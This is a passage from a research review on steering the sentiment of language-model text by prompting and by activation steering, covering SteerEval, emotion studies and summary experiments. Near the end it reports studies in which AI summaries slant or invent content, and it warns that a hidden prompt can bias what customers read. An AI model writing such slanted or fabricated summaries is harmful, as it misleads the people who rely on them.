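|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Importance of art | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Meaning of freedom | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Nature and urban development | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Unpredictable weather | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

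Scores varied a good deal from question to question, but different models scored poorly on different questions. GPT-4o scored lowest on art, which was one of Gemini 1.5 Flash's best subjects. No question produced low scores from all nine models, and the means for the ten questions ranged only from 0.30 to 0.53. Each model's score for a question is based on 12 answers, one for each state, so part of the variation is noise. Averaging over the states also hides the combinations of state and subject that mattered in the GPT-3 experiment, such as anger about love.

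The scores look low partly because the classifier is imperfect. Its own directions scored only 0.68 on test texts with known labels. When Ishikawa and Yoshino specified the states in words instead of numbers, five models did better and four did worse.

In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to express six emotions while answering 40 factual questions, such as the capital of France, and 40 subjective ones. Prompts without examples worked better on the subjective questions, while prompts with examples worked better on the factual ones. A prompt chosen for its results on one kind of question may therefore be the wrong choice for the other. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal.

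Their experiment is better evidence about the form of the prompt. They gave each prompt an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for how well a classifier's labels matched the requested emotions. The scores ranged from 0.457 to 0.785. A plain instruction to answer "expressing" the emotion scored 0.738. Putting markers such as triple quotation marks around the question lowered the score to between 0.527 and 0.700, although the request was the same. The best prompt included six examples written by one person, one for each emotion. Six examples by another person, for a different question and in a different order, scored 0.645, below the plain instruction.

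### Whether negative moods are harder to obtain

GPT-3 did badly at anger but not at negative sentiment in general. Its bleak passages about love scored 1.70, about the same as its uplifting ones at 1.67. The moods it failed to produce included disgust (0.07) and envy (0.10), but also surprise (−0.07), which need not be negative. In other experiments, positive sentiment was harder to produce. Most base models turned reviews negative more easily than positive, and when Llama 3 8B was given a plain instruction to express an emotion, it succeeded least often with joy.

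Models tend to avoid negative moods when nobody requests a mood. Sahler and Jentzsch found that 21 of gpt-3.5-turbo's 40 answers to subjective questions were joyful, 17 were neutral, one was angry and one was fearful. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma, Llama and Claude models often turned neutral or joyful when they continued or answered angry, sad or fearful posts from Reddit and Twitter. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), small Qwen and Llama models adopted a professional tone by default and rarely answered anger with anger. These results mean that the baseline rate for anger is close to zero, but they do not show that a model resists when a user asks for it.

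Two experiments requested the same mood for different subjects, with different results. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed models to "Always reply in anger", or in another emotion, and then gave them a message about an everyday event. The 480 test messages covered eight areas of life, including work, health and travel, and the events had good, bad or neutral outcomes. Llama 3.2 3B replied in the requested emotion 100% of the time for anger and 97% for happiness. Qwen2.5 7B did so 96% of the time for anger, 91% for happiness and 87% for sadness.

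All of Llama's angry replies passed, whatever area of life they concerned, even when the subject was good news. The language model that judged the replies had instructions to consider their tone rather than their content, which should exclude a calm discussion of anger. But it gave only a yes or no, so a mildly irritated reply could count as much as a furious one.

Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, found negative moods much harder to obtain in longer conversations. They assigned moods to characters played by language models and had pairs of characters talk for 20 rounds. When the assigned mood was negative, the replies were often more than two steps too positive on a five-step scale. One character assigned a very unpleasant mood began by predicting disaster but was soon laughing along with a cheerful partner. Some of the error arises because a reply can miss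 "very negative" only by being too positive, but requests for positive moods did not produce errors as large.

The replies in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were at most two sentences long, so perhaps an instruction can easily start a negative mood but is less able to sustain it against a friendly partner. The two experiments also used different measures, and a strict scale will show shortfalls that a yes-or-no judgment misses.

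Safety training may explain why a model avoids negative moods. Activation steering failed to produce anger in Qwen2.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety training, but the same model readily expressed anger when the prompt asked for it. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) argues that safety training makes models worse at playing villains, who need to be cruel or deceitful, but that concerns a character's conduct more than the sentiment of a text.

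If safety training blocks some requests for negative sentiment, it probably does so on sensitive subjects, such as a religion or a living politician. The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Ishikawa and Yoshino used everyday events and general questions, on models released in 2024 or earlier. They don't show whether the leading models of 2026 would write as angrily about a religion as about a delayed train.

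## Prompting and activation steering tested on the same requests

A request for an enthusiastic answer may give only the aim (high enthusiasm), specify a manner (celebratory emphasis), or require a particular word ("hooray"). In March 2026, Xu and colleagues released SteerEval, a set of tests built around these three levels of detail. It tests prompting and activation steering on the same requests, so it compares the two methods as well as the levels.

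### How SteerEval makes and checks its questions

SteerEval covers sentiment, personality and features of language such as repetition, with eight targets at each level in each domain. A language model wrote the targets, the questions and the sample answers.

For each target, the model first wrote questions about situations where the target would matter. It then rewrote every question so that an ordinary answer would lean towards something else. In an example from the instructions, where the target is pride, "How did you achieve such great success?" becomes a question about which mentors or teammates helped. An ordinary answer to the new question would express gratitude, so a proud answer is better evidence that the steering worked. The rewriting keeps the baseline low, but not at zero, because some unsteered answers are enthusiastic anyway.

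The model also wrote two short answers to each question, one with the target quality and one with its opposite, differing in as few words as possible. Xu and colleagues used these pairs both to compute their steering vectors and as examples in few-shot prompts. Each target has 70 questions for training, 5 for tuning and 30 for testing. With eight targets per level, each sentiment score is based on 240 answers.

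A program checked the format of the data, and professional annotators checked the content independently before settling disagreements together. The reviewers kept a target only if they all approved it. In a human check of a random fifth of the dataset, 94.1% of the items passed. The checkers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Too few items failed to explain the large differences in the results.

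### How SteerEval scores the answers

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer from 0 to 4 on three scales. The concept score measures how strongly the answer shows the target. It is 0 if the target is absent, 1 if the answer misuses it or merely copies its wording, 2 for a passing mention, 3 if it is clear but not the main focus, and 4 if it dominates. The instruction score measures whether the answer is about the question's topic, and the fluency score measures the quality of the language.

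The harmonic mean combines the three scores, $C$, $I$ and $F$:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer that scores 2 for concept and 4 on the other two scales has a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 3.0, compared with an ordinary average of 3.33. If any score is 0, the harmonic mean counts as 0. An answer therefore gets 0 overall if it is fluent but has none of the requested sentiment, or if it has the sentiment but answers a different question.

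The published harmonic means depend on whether the scores are averaged before or after the formula is applied. With a zero-shot prompt asking only for the aim, Gemma's average sentiment scores on the three scales were 2.87, 3.86 and 3.92. The harmonic mean of these averages is 3.48, but the published figure is 3.18, apparently because Xu and colleagues applied the formula to each answer and then averaged the results. For example, if one answer scores 4 on all three scales and another scores 0 for concept and 4 on the other two, their harmonic means are 4 and 0, which average 2, whereas averaging the scores first would give 3. The gap between 3.48 and 3.18 therefore suggests that some of Gemma's answers missed the requested sentiment almost entirely.

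People also gave concept scores to 432 of the answers. Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1 mini's at 0.81 for aims, 0.83 for manners and 0.96 for required words or other concrete features. It is easier to agree on whether a word is present than on whether an answer is enthusiastic. The last correlation may also be high because most vectors scored close to zero on concrete features while the prompts scored well, and raters rarely confuse such different answers.

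### Results for sentiment

The test used instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It included prompts with and without examples, and three kinds of steering vector. DiffMean, the common kind, is the difference between the model's average internal values for wanted and unwanted answers. PCA uses the direction along which the internal values vary most. RePS trains a vector to make the model favor the wanted answers. The test applied each vector in a single layer, at a strength chosen separately for each target.

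The table gives the concept scores for sentiment, with Gemma, Qwen and Llama in that order in each cell.

| Method | Aim | Manner | Required word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.40 / 0.86 / 1.09 | 1.18 / 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 2.87 / 2.67 / 3.12 | 3.15 / 2.73 / 2.93 | 2.57 / 2.36 / 2.38 |
| Prompt with three examples | 2.97 / 2.93 / 3.21 | 2.94 / 3.08 / 3.26 | 2.37 / 2.76 / 2.71 |
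| PCA vector | 1.86 / 1.37 / 1.26 | 1.68 / 1.13 / 1.80 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| DiffMean vector | 2.79 / 2.44 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.25 / 2.43 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| RePS vector | 3.27 / 2.93 / 2.85 | 2.75 / 2.48 / 2.85 | 1.65 / 1.25 / 0.72 |

A zero-shot prompt worked at every level of detail. Its scores were lowest when the request was for a particular word, but the baseline scores were lowest there too. Asking for the aim raised the score by 1.5 to 2.0 points, and asking for a particular word raised it by about 2.4 to 2.6, so the lower scores don't mean that the models responded less to the more detailed request.

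Adding three examples, each with a wanted and an unwanted answer, helped Qwen and Llama at every level. Gemma gained 0.10 for the aim but lost about 0.2 each for the manner and the required word. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5, the standard error of the difference between two of these means is about 0.14. Gemma's losses could then easily be due to chance, while Qwen's and Llama's gains of 0.33 to 0.40 on the two more detailed levels are probably real. Three examples also raised Gemma's score for concrete features in the personality domain from 2.87 to 3.18, so examples do not seem to hurt Gemma in general.

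In a separate test with up to 16 examples, the first few usually gave most of the benefit for aims and manners. For concrete features, more examples often did little and sometimes lowered the score. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model copies incidental wording from the extra examples, or that this wording interferes with an already precise request.

The RePS steering vector had a higher concept score than the zero-shot prompt on Gemma and Qwen, but its answers were less relevant to the question. On Qwen, the instruction score was 2.97 with RePS and 3.95 with the prompt, so the prompt had the higher harmonic mean, at 2.94 to 2.76. On Gemma, the harmonic means were about the same, at 3.21 for RePS and 3.18 for the prompt. The prompt with three examples had a higher harmonic mean than every vector, on all three models and at all three levels.

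### Why a required word is a different test

Requiring "hooray" tests whether the model includes a word more than it tests sentiment. A joyful answer scores 0 if it lacks the word. Xu and colleagues chose words and other features that rarely appear unless someone asks for them, so the baseline is zero. They compare the three levels to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it does so and what physically carries it out. They suggest that the finer levels need deeper processing, but a model can include a given word simply by copying it from the prompt.

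The harmonic mean allows a rough estimate of how often the models complied. Gemma's average of 2.57 does not show this directly, because a passing use of the word may earn only 2 points. If every answer that complied had received the same concept score, Gemma's published averages would fit a compliance rate of about 85% and a score of 3.0 for those answers. The same calculation gives a compliance rate of about 75% for Qwen and Llama. Real scores vary more than this assumes, so these rates are approximate, but a request for one word evidently failed fairly often on these models.

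The DiffMean and PCA vectors almost never produced the required word. A fixed vector pushes the whole answer in one direction, which suits a general tone better than a single rare word. The strength selected as best was usually the lowest of all those selected, presumably because no strength made the word appear. RePS did better, scoring between 0.72 and 1.65, so training a vector to favor particular answers can partly overcome the problem.

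Acting in only a single layer also put SteerEval's vectors at a disadvantage. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, a fixed vector produced personality traits much more strongly when it acted in every layer. SteerEval therefore shows that prompts beat these particular vectors, and a better vector might narrow the gap. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at first. These networks split a model's internal values into many separate features that researchers can use for steering. *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark from which SteerEval took its zero-shot prompt, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later showed in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to AxBench's reference method, a light form of further training, when researchers select and label the features more carefully.

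### Three comparisons with different results

Other studies have ranked the methods differently. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, found few-shot prompts the most effective for named emotions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found activation steering slightly more effective for personality traits. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, shifted fear and sadness in continued text more with steering vectors than with a prompt.

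| Study | Models | Task | Form of prompt | Judge of the target quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-tuned | Answer a question | Zero-shot and few-shot | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Describe feelings, recount a memory or complete an ambiguous scene | Zero-shot and few-shot | GPT-4o |
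| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer a question in character | Zero-shot | GPT-4.1 |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | Continue a text cut off halfway | Zero-shot | Emotion classifier |

All four studies used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between model families cannot explain all of the disagreement. The studies also differ in what the model was asked to do, how it was asked, and whether it had been trained to follow instructions.

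### Named emotions and the value of examples

Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama towards emotions such as anger, guilt, joy and pride. GPT-4o labeled the emotion in each open-ended answer. Unsteered answers scored 5.0 for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Answers with the requested emotion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 77.5% | 4.8 |
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 4.6 |
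| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector in all layers, moderate strength | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector in all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Further training on examples | 73.5% | 4.8 |

The strongest vector produced the requested emotion most often, but its text was barely usable, with a coherence of 1.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the few-shot prompt. The researchers ruled out this setting when choosing methods to analyze further, because they excluded any with an average text quality below 4. The few-shot prompt led among the remaining methods. The results don't include a rate for the unsteered model, so they support a ranking of the methods but don't show how much each one changed the model's behavior.

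The prompts also had a perfect score when the model had to pick its current emotion from a list. This is weak evidence of steering because the prompt had already named the emotion, and the model only had to repeat it. The form of the question can also greatly change a method's score. The moderate vector in all layers produced the right emotion in 72.7% of open-ended answers but succeeded only 1.7% of the time on the list task.

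Five of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers each. Few-shot prompting won most often at expressing the requested emotion, followed by the vector in two middle layers. GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order, but with larger margins. As with the one-word edit on GPT-2, the automatic measure seems to have given the better method a larger lead than human readers did.

Examples added about 10 points here. They were first-person accounts of the requested emotion, so they gave the model material and a tone to imitate. With gpt-3.5-turbo, Sahler and Jentzsch found examples less dependable. Only two of their few-shot prompts beat the best zero-shot prompt, and adding more examples did not steadily improve the results. Prompts whose examples all showed one emotion scored 0.725, lower than those that covered six.

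Sahler and Jentzsch also tried chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model reason about the task before it answers. Without examples, these generally did worse than plain zero-shot prompts. Adding written reasoning to their best set of examples lowered its score from 0.785 to 0.697, below that of a plain instruction. Step-by-step reasoning may not help a model express a named emotion. Asking the model to answer as a particular character did about as well as the plain instruction. Across these studies, a few good examples often help, but a user cannot assume that any particular set will improve on a clear request.

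### Personality traits and the cost to relevance

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviors, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, and the manner of famous scientists. Their prompt told the model who it was and asked a question, with no examples. For steering, they computed a DiffMean vector from prompts that encouraged or discouraged each behavior and added it in one middle layer. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

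For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and prompting the same model averaged 87.9. For stock characters, steering scored only 67.1 and prompting scored 88.7. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to write as Marie Curie. Sentiment is closer to a tendency than to knowledge, so by this argument activation steering should work fairly well for it.

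SteerEval has a similar result for personality, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. When the request gave only an aim, DiffMean scored 3.16, 2.77 and 2.51 on Gemma, Qwen and Llama, while the zero-shot prompt scored 2.57, 2.41 and 2.07. With three examples, however, the prompt tied with DiffMean on the harmonic mean for Gemma and beat it for Qwen and Llama. Bas and Novak did not test a few-shot prompt, so they compared their vectors with the weaker form of prompting.

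Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the trait and the test. For extraversion, a steering vector added to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on two tests, one based on reactions to everyday situations and one on writing style. Prompting was still better overall across the five personality traits they tested.

A trait score alone is weak evidence that an answer is useful. Averaged over all 50 behaviors, steering cut relevance to 44.0 out of 100, while the two models that Bas and Novak prompted scored 78.6 and 82.4. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering averages may include strengths far above the best one, in which case they overstate the damage. But there are no separate relevance or coherence figures for personality, so the answers that averaged 90.8 may also have been off topic. A combined score like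 SteerEval's harmonic mean would have penalized that.

A search over steering strengths in the same paper also weakens the evidence for the 2.9-point lead. In that search, stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the opposite of the main result. Bas and Novak do not explain the discrepancy.

### Continuing a text with a base model

Eshraghi and colleagues cut neutral texts in half and had base models continue them in a way that expressed fear or sadness. Their prompt began "You are an expert at writing text to express", followed by the name of the emotion and a request for a continuation. They tried various wordings on separate texts and kept the one that best produced the target emotion.

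The two steering methods add a vector at only some of the generated tokens. One picks the tokens where the model's internal values are furthest from the target emotion, and the other also considers how the text has developed over the last few tokens. Both shifted an emotion classifier's scores more than the prompt did once they steered more than a small share of the tokens. With about half the tokens steered, the second method achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token.

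The paper's comment that prompting "fails to achieve a consistent shift" also refers only to sample outputs. In one, the model was asked to continue "Nothing but net. He got a" sadly, but it wrote about a boy whose perfect score on a math test made his parents proud. In another, the prompt produced fear, though the whole continuation was "I'm scared!" Prompting therefore had some effect, but it was unreliable and weaker than that of well-placed vectors.

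This result fits the older experiments on GPT-2, another base model, where style prompting barely changed the sentiment of continuations. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B responded well to prompts in both SteerEval and the emotion study, while the base version responded weakly here. Because the two versions started from the same base model, the difference is good evidence that instruction tuning matters. However, the tasks and judges also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. A test that settles the question would have an instruction-tuned model continue the same half-texts and use the same classifier to judge the results.

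As with GPT-2, an opening for the model to continue, such as the heading "A frightening story", might have worked better than a request. The researchers tried prompts with different phrasings and degrees of forcefulness, but this does not show whether they tried an opening of this kind.

Prompting reduced the models' helpfulness less than steering every token did. Eshraghi and colleagues had the models answer ordinary questions while steering them towards fear or sadness, and two language models compared each answer with an unsteered one. They preferred the prompted answers 48% to 50% of the time, so prompting made almost no difference to quality. When a vector acted on every token, they preferred the steered answers only 38% to 41% of the time. Prompting may have done better partly because it changed the answers less. The experiment can't rule this out, since it did not measure how much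 fear or sadness the answers contained.

### Results on larger models

The three models in SteerEval date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so its scores do not show what the leading models of 2026 can do. Its ranking of the methods might hold better than the scores. Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated their emotion tests on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and on two smaller models from other families, and found the same broad pattern, with prompting ahead.

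Larger models seem to remain more stable under strong steering. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) steered emotions in models of about 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reports that the larger models gave more stable answers under strong steering and were more expressive without it. The average gains from steering were 21%, 17% and 20% respectively, so they did not clearly rise or fall with model size. All three were measured against a baseline with deliberately flattened emotion, so they are probably larger than the gains over ordinary answers would be.

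Bas and Novak gave their zero-shot prompts to a GPT-4-class model as well as to Llama 3.1 8B. The two models differed by only 4 points in relevance and had nearly the same coherence, so the simplest requests may show little of what a stronger model can do. Requests to write in a certain manner or include a certain word leave more room for improvement, since the small models in SteerEval often fell short on them.

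None of these comparisons tested a leading model of 2026. Such a model would probably include a required word almost every time, but that would be little evidence of how well it controls sentiment. Activation steering is also harder to test on leading models because it requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that offer a model only through a website or programming interface do not usually provide.

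## Changing the sentiment of a summary

In SteerEval, where prompting usually beat activation steering, the models could choose what to say. A summary has to report what is in its source text, so the source's own sentiment limits how positive or negative an accurate summary can be. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; final version March 2026) tested both methods under this limit. It concluded that prompting preserves summary quality but gives weaker control, that strong activation steering leads to repetition and invented facts, and that combining the methods gives the best control. Its results support most of this, but at strengths that leave a summary readable, prompting controlled sentiment about as well as activation steering did.

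### How a positive summary becomes false

Here is a made-up complaint: "The dishwasher came nine days late with a cracked door. It took three phone calls to get the door replaced. It cleans well, but I won't order from this shop again."

| Summary | How it compares with the complaint |
|---|---|
| The dishwasher cleans well, but it came late and damaged, and the customer won't use the shop again. | Accurate and roughly as negative as the source |
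| The dishwasher cleans well, and the shop replaced its cracked door. | Every statement is true, but the delay, the phone calls and the customer's verdict are missing |
| A happy customer praises a dishwasher that cleans well and a shop that quickly replaced its door. | The customer is not happy with the shop, and the replacement was not quick |

The second summary already includes all the good news in the complaint, so a model can only make it much more positive by inventing something. LaMDA also added facts when it rewrote reviews, but turning cold soup into hot soup was part of that task, while in a summary it would be an error. An article about a plane crash may contain no good news, and then no accurate summary of it can be positive.

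Summaries may also be harder to steer because people usually write them in an impersonal style. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed steering vectors for 36 writing preferences from answers to short questions, then applied them to summaries and emails. Many of the vectors had a weaker effect on these tasks, and more of them weakened on summaries than on emails. But the two tasks had different preferences, such as rhyme for summaries and sarcasm for emails, so the task itself may not be the cause.

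### Models, prompts and measures

Braun and colleagues tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The models summarized invented messenger conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. Most settings used 250 randomly chosen texts. The prompt for a positive news summary was:

```
Write a three sentence summary of the article emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints.
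Article:
{article}
Summary:
```

For a negative summary, the model had to emphasize "negative consequences, criticisms and concerns", and the neutral prompt had no such instruction. The paper also prints a longer version of the positive prompt, which asks for favorable details "presented in the article", but it is unclear which version the models received. Both versions ask the model to emphasize good news, and neither asks it to make any up. All the prompts were zero-shot, so the study did not test the few-shot prompts that did best in SteerEval.

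For activation steering, the researchers used 100 pairs of sentences, one positive and one negative on the same topic. They computed a DiffMean vector from the model's internal values at the end of each sentence, multiplied it by a strength from −5 to 5, and added it in middle-to-late layers while the model wrote. Since the vector came from single sentences with no source text, it pushes the model towards positive language in general, whether or not the article contains any good news.

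The sentiment score runs from −1 to 1 and averages the scores from a trained classifier and VADER, which applies a list of emotional words and rules for cases such as negation. To measure quality, the researchers compared each summary with one written by a person, using BERTScore and ROUGE, which counts shared words and runs of words. They also measured perplexity and the variety of word pairs.

### Prompting and activation steering on their own

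The most detailed results are for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on news articles.

| Method | Score when aiming for negative | Score when aiming for positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Sentiment prompt | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Activation steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Activation steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

The positive prompt raised the score by 0.35, and activation steering at strength 1 raised it by 0.28. With 250 articles for each, the gap between them is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Activation steering was clearly stronger only at strength 2.

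The same prompts had a larger effect on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Braun and colleagues report that prompting and activation steering performed about equally well in larger models, so their conclusion that prompting gives weaker control applies mainly to small models and to strong activation steering.

The two measures behind the negative prompt's score of −0.30 gave different results. VADER fell from −0.02 to −0.42, while the classifier fell only from −0.13 to −0.18. Perhaps the model used more words like "criticism" and "concerns", which were in the prompt, without making the summaries much more negative overall. With activation steering at strength −1, the two measures were close, at −0.29 and −0.32.

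Some news is good and some is bad, so accurate summaries of 250 articles should vary in sentiment. The standard deviation of the sentiment scores was 0.5 with the neutral prompt and still 0.4 with the positive prompt. At strength 2 it was 0.1, and nearly every summary was very positive whatever the article was about. Scores can't exceed 1, which accounts for some of the narrowing, but accurate summaries of ordinary news are unlikely to be this uniform.

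### Combining the two

In the combined tests, the researchers used the positive prompt when steering towards positive sentiment and the negative prompt when steering towards negative. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the combination moved the average score to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5. Activation steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift.

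The combined tests don't show how much the vector added to the prompt, because they go straight from a neutral prompt with no vector to a sentiment prompt with a vector at strength 0.5. The first step therefore includes the whole effect of the prompt. In another comparison, a vector at strength 0.5 without a sentiment prompt changed the score by less than 0.25, and adding the prompt more than doubled the change. If the two effects add up, the prompt contributed more than the vector did. In the Llama models, increasing the strength beyond the first step added little. Testing the sentiment prompt without a vector, on the same scale, would show whether the vector helps enough to be worth building.

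Braun and colleagues recommend the combination at moderate strengths. For sentiment, the best range seems to be from 0.5 to about 1, where the combination produced large shifts with a small but visible loss of quality. At higher strengths, it loses its advantage over activation steering alone and can also do more damage to the text.

Even at strength 1, the combination can add opinions. One article was about a French restaurant owner who named a very large burger after the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. With a neutral prompt and no vector, Llama 3.1 8B listed the ingredients and the price. The negative version called the burger "a cynical attempt to capitalize" on the player's fame and predicted that it would put off many diners. The positive version left out the price and predicted that the burger would remain "a culinary icon for years to come". A reader would have no way of knowing whether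 these judgments came from the article or the model.

### Invented facts and repetition

As activation steering got stronger, the models first invented facts in their summaries that fitted the requested sentiment, then began to repeat words associated with it. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

An article about the airline Finnair illustrates the first stage. Without a vector, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that, after criticism on social media, the airline withdrew a claim that it had not flown over Ukraine. With the vector at strength 1.5, it wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". In this version, Finnair also expressed sympathy to Singapore Airlines, although the aircraft shot down over Ukraine belonged to Malaysia Airlines. The summary also said both that Finnair still flew over Ukraine and that it had decided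 not to.

The researchers checked 25 news summaries by hand in each setting and counted statements that contradicted the source.

| Model | Strength −1.5 | No activation steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In total, the 100 steered summaries contained 26 contradictions and the 50 unsteered ones contained 5. The samples are too small for a precise estimate, particularly for the larger model, but the count rose in both models with steering in either direction.

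Automatic measures can miss such errors. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed stable for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, although the manual check found more contradictions at both ends of that range. One false word, such as "praised" instead of "criticized", hardly changes how many words a summary shares with a reference.

This matters for the claim that prompting preserves quality, because the researchers counted contradictions only for activation steering. For prompting, they relied on the automatic measures, which changed very little. The sentiment prompts made the output slightly less similar to the human summaries, probably because those summaries were neutral. A request for emphasis probably causes fewer inventions than a strong vector, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also did not count contradictions when they combined prompting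 with steering.

GPT-5 mini also rated how faithful summaries were to their sources, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.93 without activation steering, 0.92 at strength 1, 0.84 at 1.5 and 0.69 at 2. These summaries appear to have been steered for simpler language, since they became simpler as the strength rose from −5 to 1. The ratings are a rough guide to the strength at which steering starts to make summaries less faithful, but steering for sentiment may do more harm at the same strength. In the manual check, steering for simpler or more complex language produced 15 contradictions in 100 summaries, compared with 26 for sentiment.

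The researchers limited the damage by steering only when necessary, skipping any token whose internal values were already more positive than the average positive example's. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the damage on all three kinds of text. It also weakened the effect on sentiment by about 0.1 for news and scientific papers, but not for conversations. The prefix steering of Zhu and Zhu instead limits the damage by stopping after the first one or few tokens.

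### Whether sentiment was easier to move

Braun and colleagues also tried to control how simple a summary's language was, how much the summary focused on a given topic, and how toxic (insulting or hateful) it was. Sentiment was one of the easier attributes to change. On the smallest Llama, the positive prompt moved the sentiment score by about 0.7 of its standard deviation and the negative prompt by about 0.4. Requests for simpler or more complex language moved the estimated school grade needed to read the summary by 0.4 to 0.5 of its standard deviation. A request to focus on a topic raised the topic score only from 0.14 to 0.16. Toxicity stayed near zero with prompting and with activation steering below strength 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

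### Whether weak control is a failure

Judged by sentiment score alone, the false summary of the dishwasher complaint is the most successful of the three. A model that stops at the second summary scores lower because the source limits how positive an accurate summary can be. To distinguish this limit from the effect of a weak prompt, researchers could have people write the most positive accurate summary of each article and measure how close the model came to its sentiment. Without that comparison, a score of 0.27 could mean that the prompt was weak or that the articles contained little good news.

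The results for different model sizes suggest that the smallest Llama partly failed to follow the prompt. Given the same request, the larger Llamas changed the sentiment of their summaries more. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter model, also contradicted its sources less often than the smallest model when neither was steered. If accuracy were the only thing limiting the smallest model's change in sentiment, we would expect the more accurate model to have changed less.

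Models also sometimes change the sentiment of a source when nobody asks them to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used GPT-4o mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment barely changed the rate, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

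Some of these changes are debatable. One reviewer praised a tablet at length before saying they were returning it, and GPT-4o mini labeled the review neutral and its summary negative. The summary mentioned the return, so it arguably conveyed the reviewer's verdict well.

A slanted summary can affect what people do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, and attributes this to positive framing. The direction of the slant varies between tests, however. Alessa and colleagues found that review summaries most often turned positive reviews neutral, while Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were too positive on average, most of all for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Quan argues that such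 summaries may meet the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception, which covers claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a decision.

A reader who asks for the good news in an article knows that the summary leaves out the bad news. If a shop puts the same request in a hidden prompt, its customers do not know this, and the summary can mislead them even if every statement in it is true.

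## Asking for an exact degree of sentiment

Most of the requests so far named only a direction, such as "more positive", and SteerEval varied how specific a request was, not how much sentiment it asked for. An editor may want a particular amount, such as a sentence that is slightly negative but not harsh. *SENSESHIFT* tested whether models can meet such a request when the amount is given as a number. Each test used a random sentence from a short story or a Yelp review, and a random target between −1 and 1. The model saw the whole text and had to rewrite the sentence so that it had the target sentiment and still made sense in its place. The prompt explained that −1 is the most negative and 1 the most positive, but it gave no example sentences for values such as −0.8 or 0.3.

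### How VADER scores a sentence

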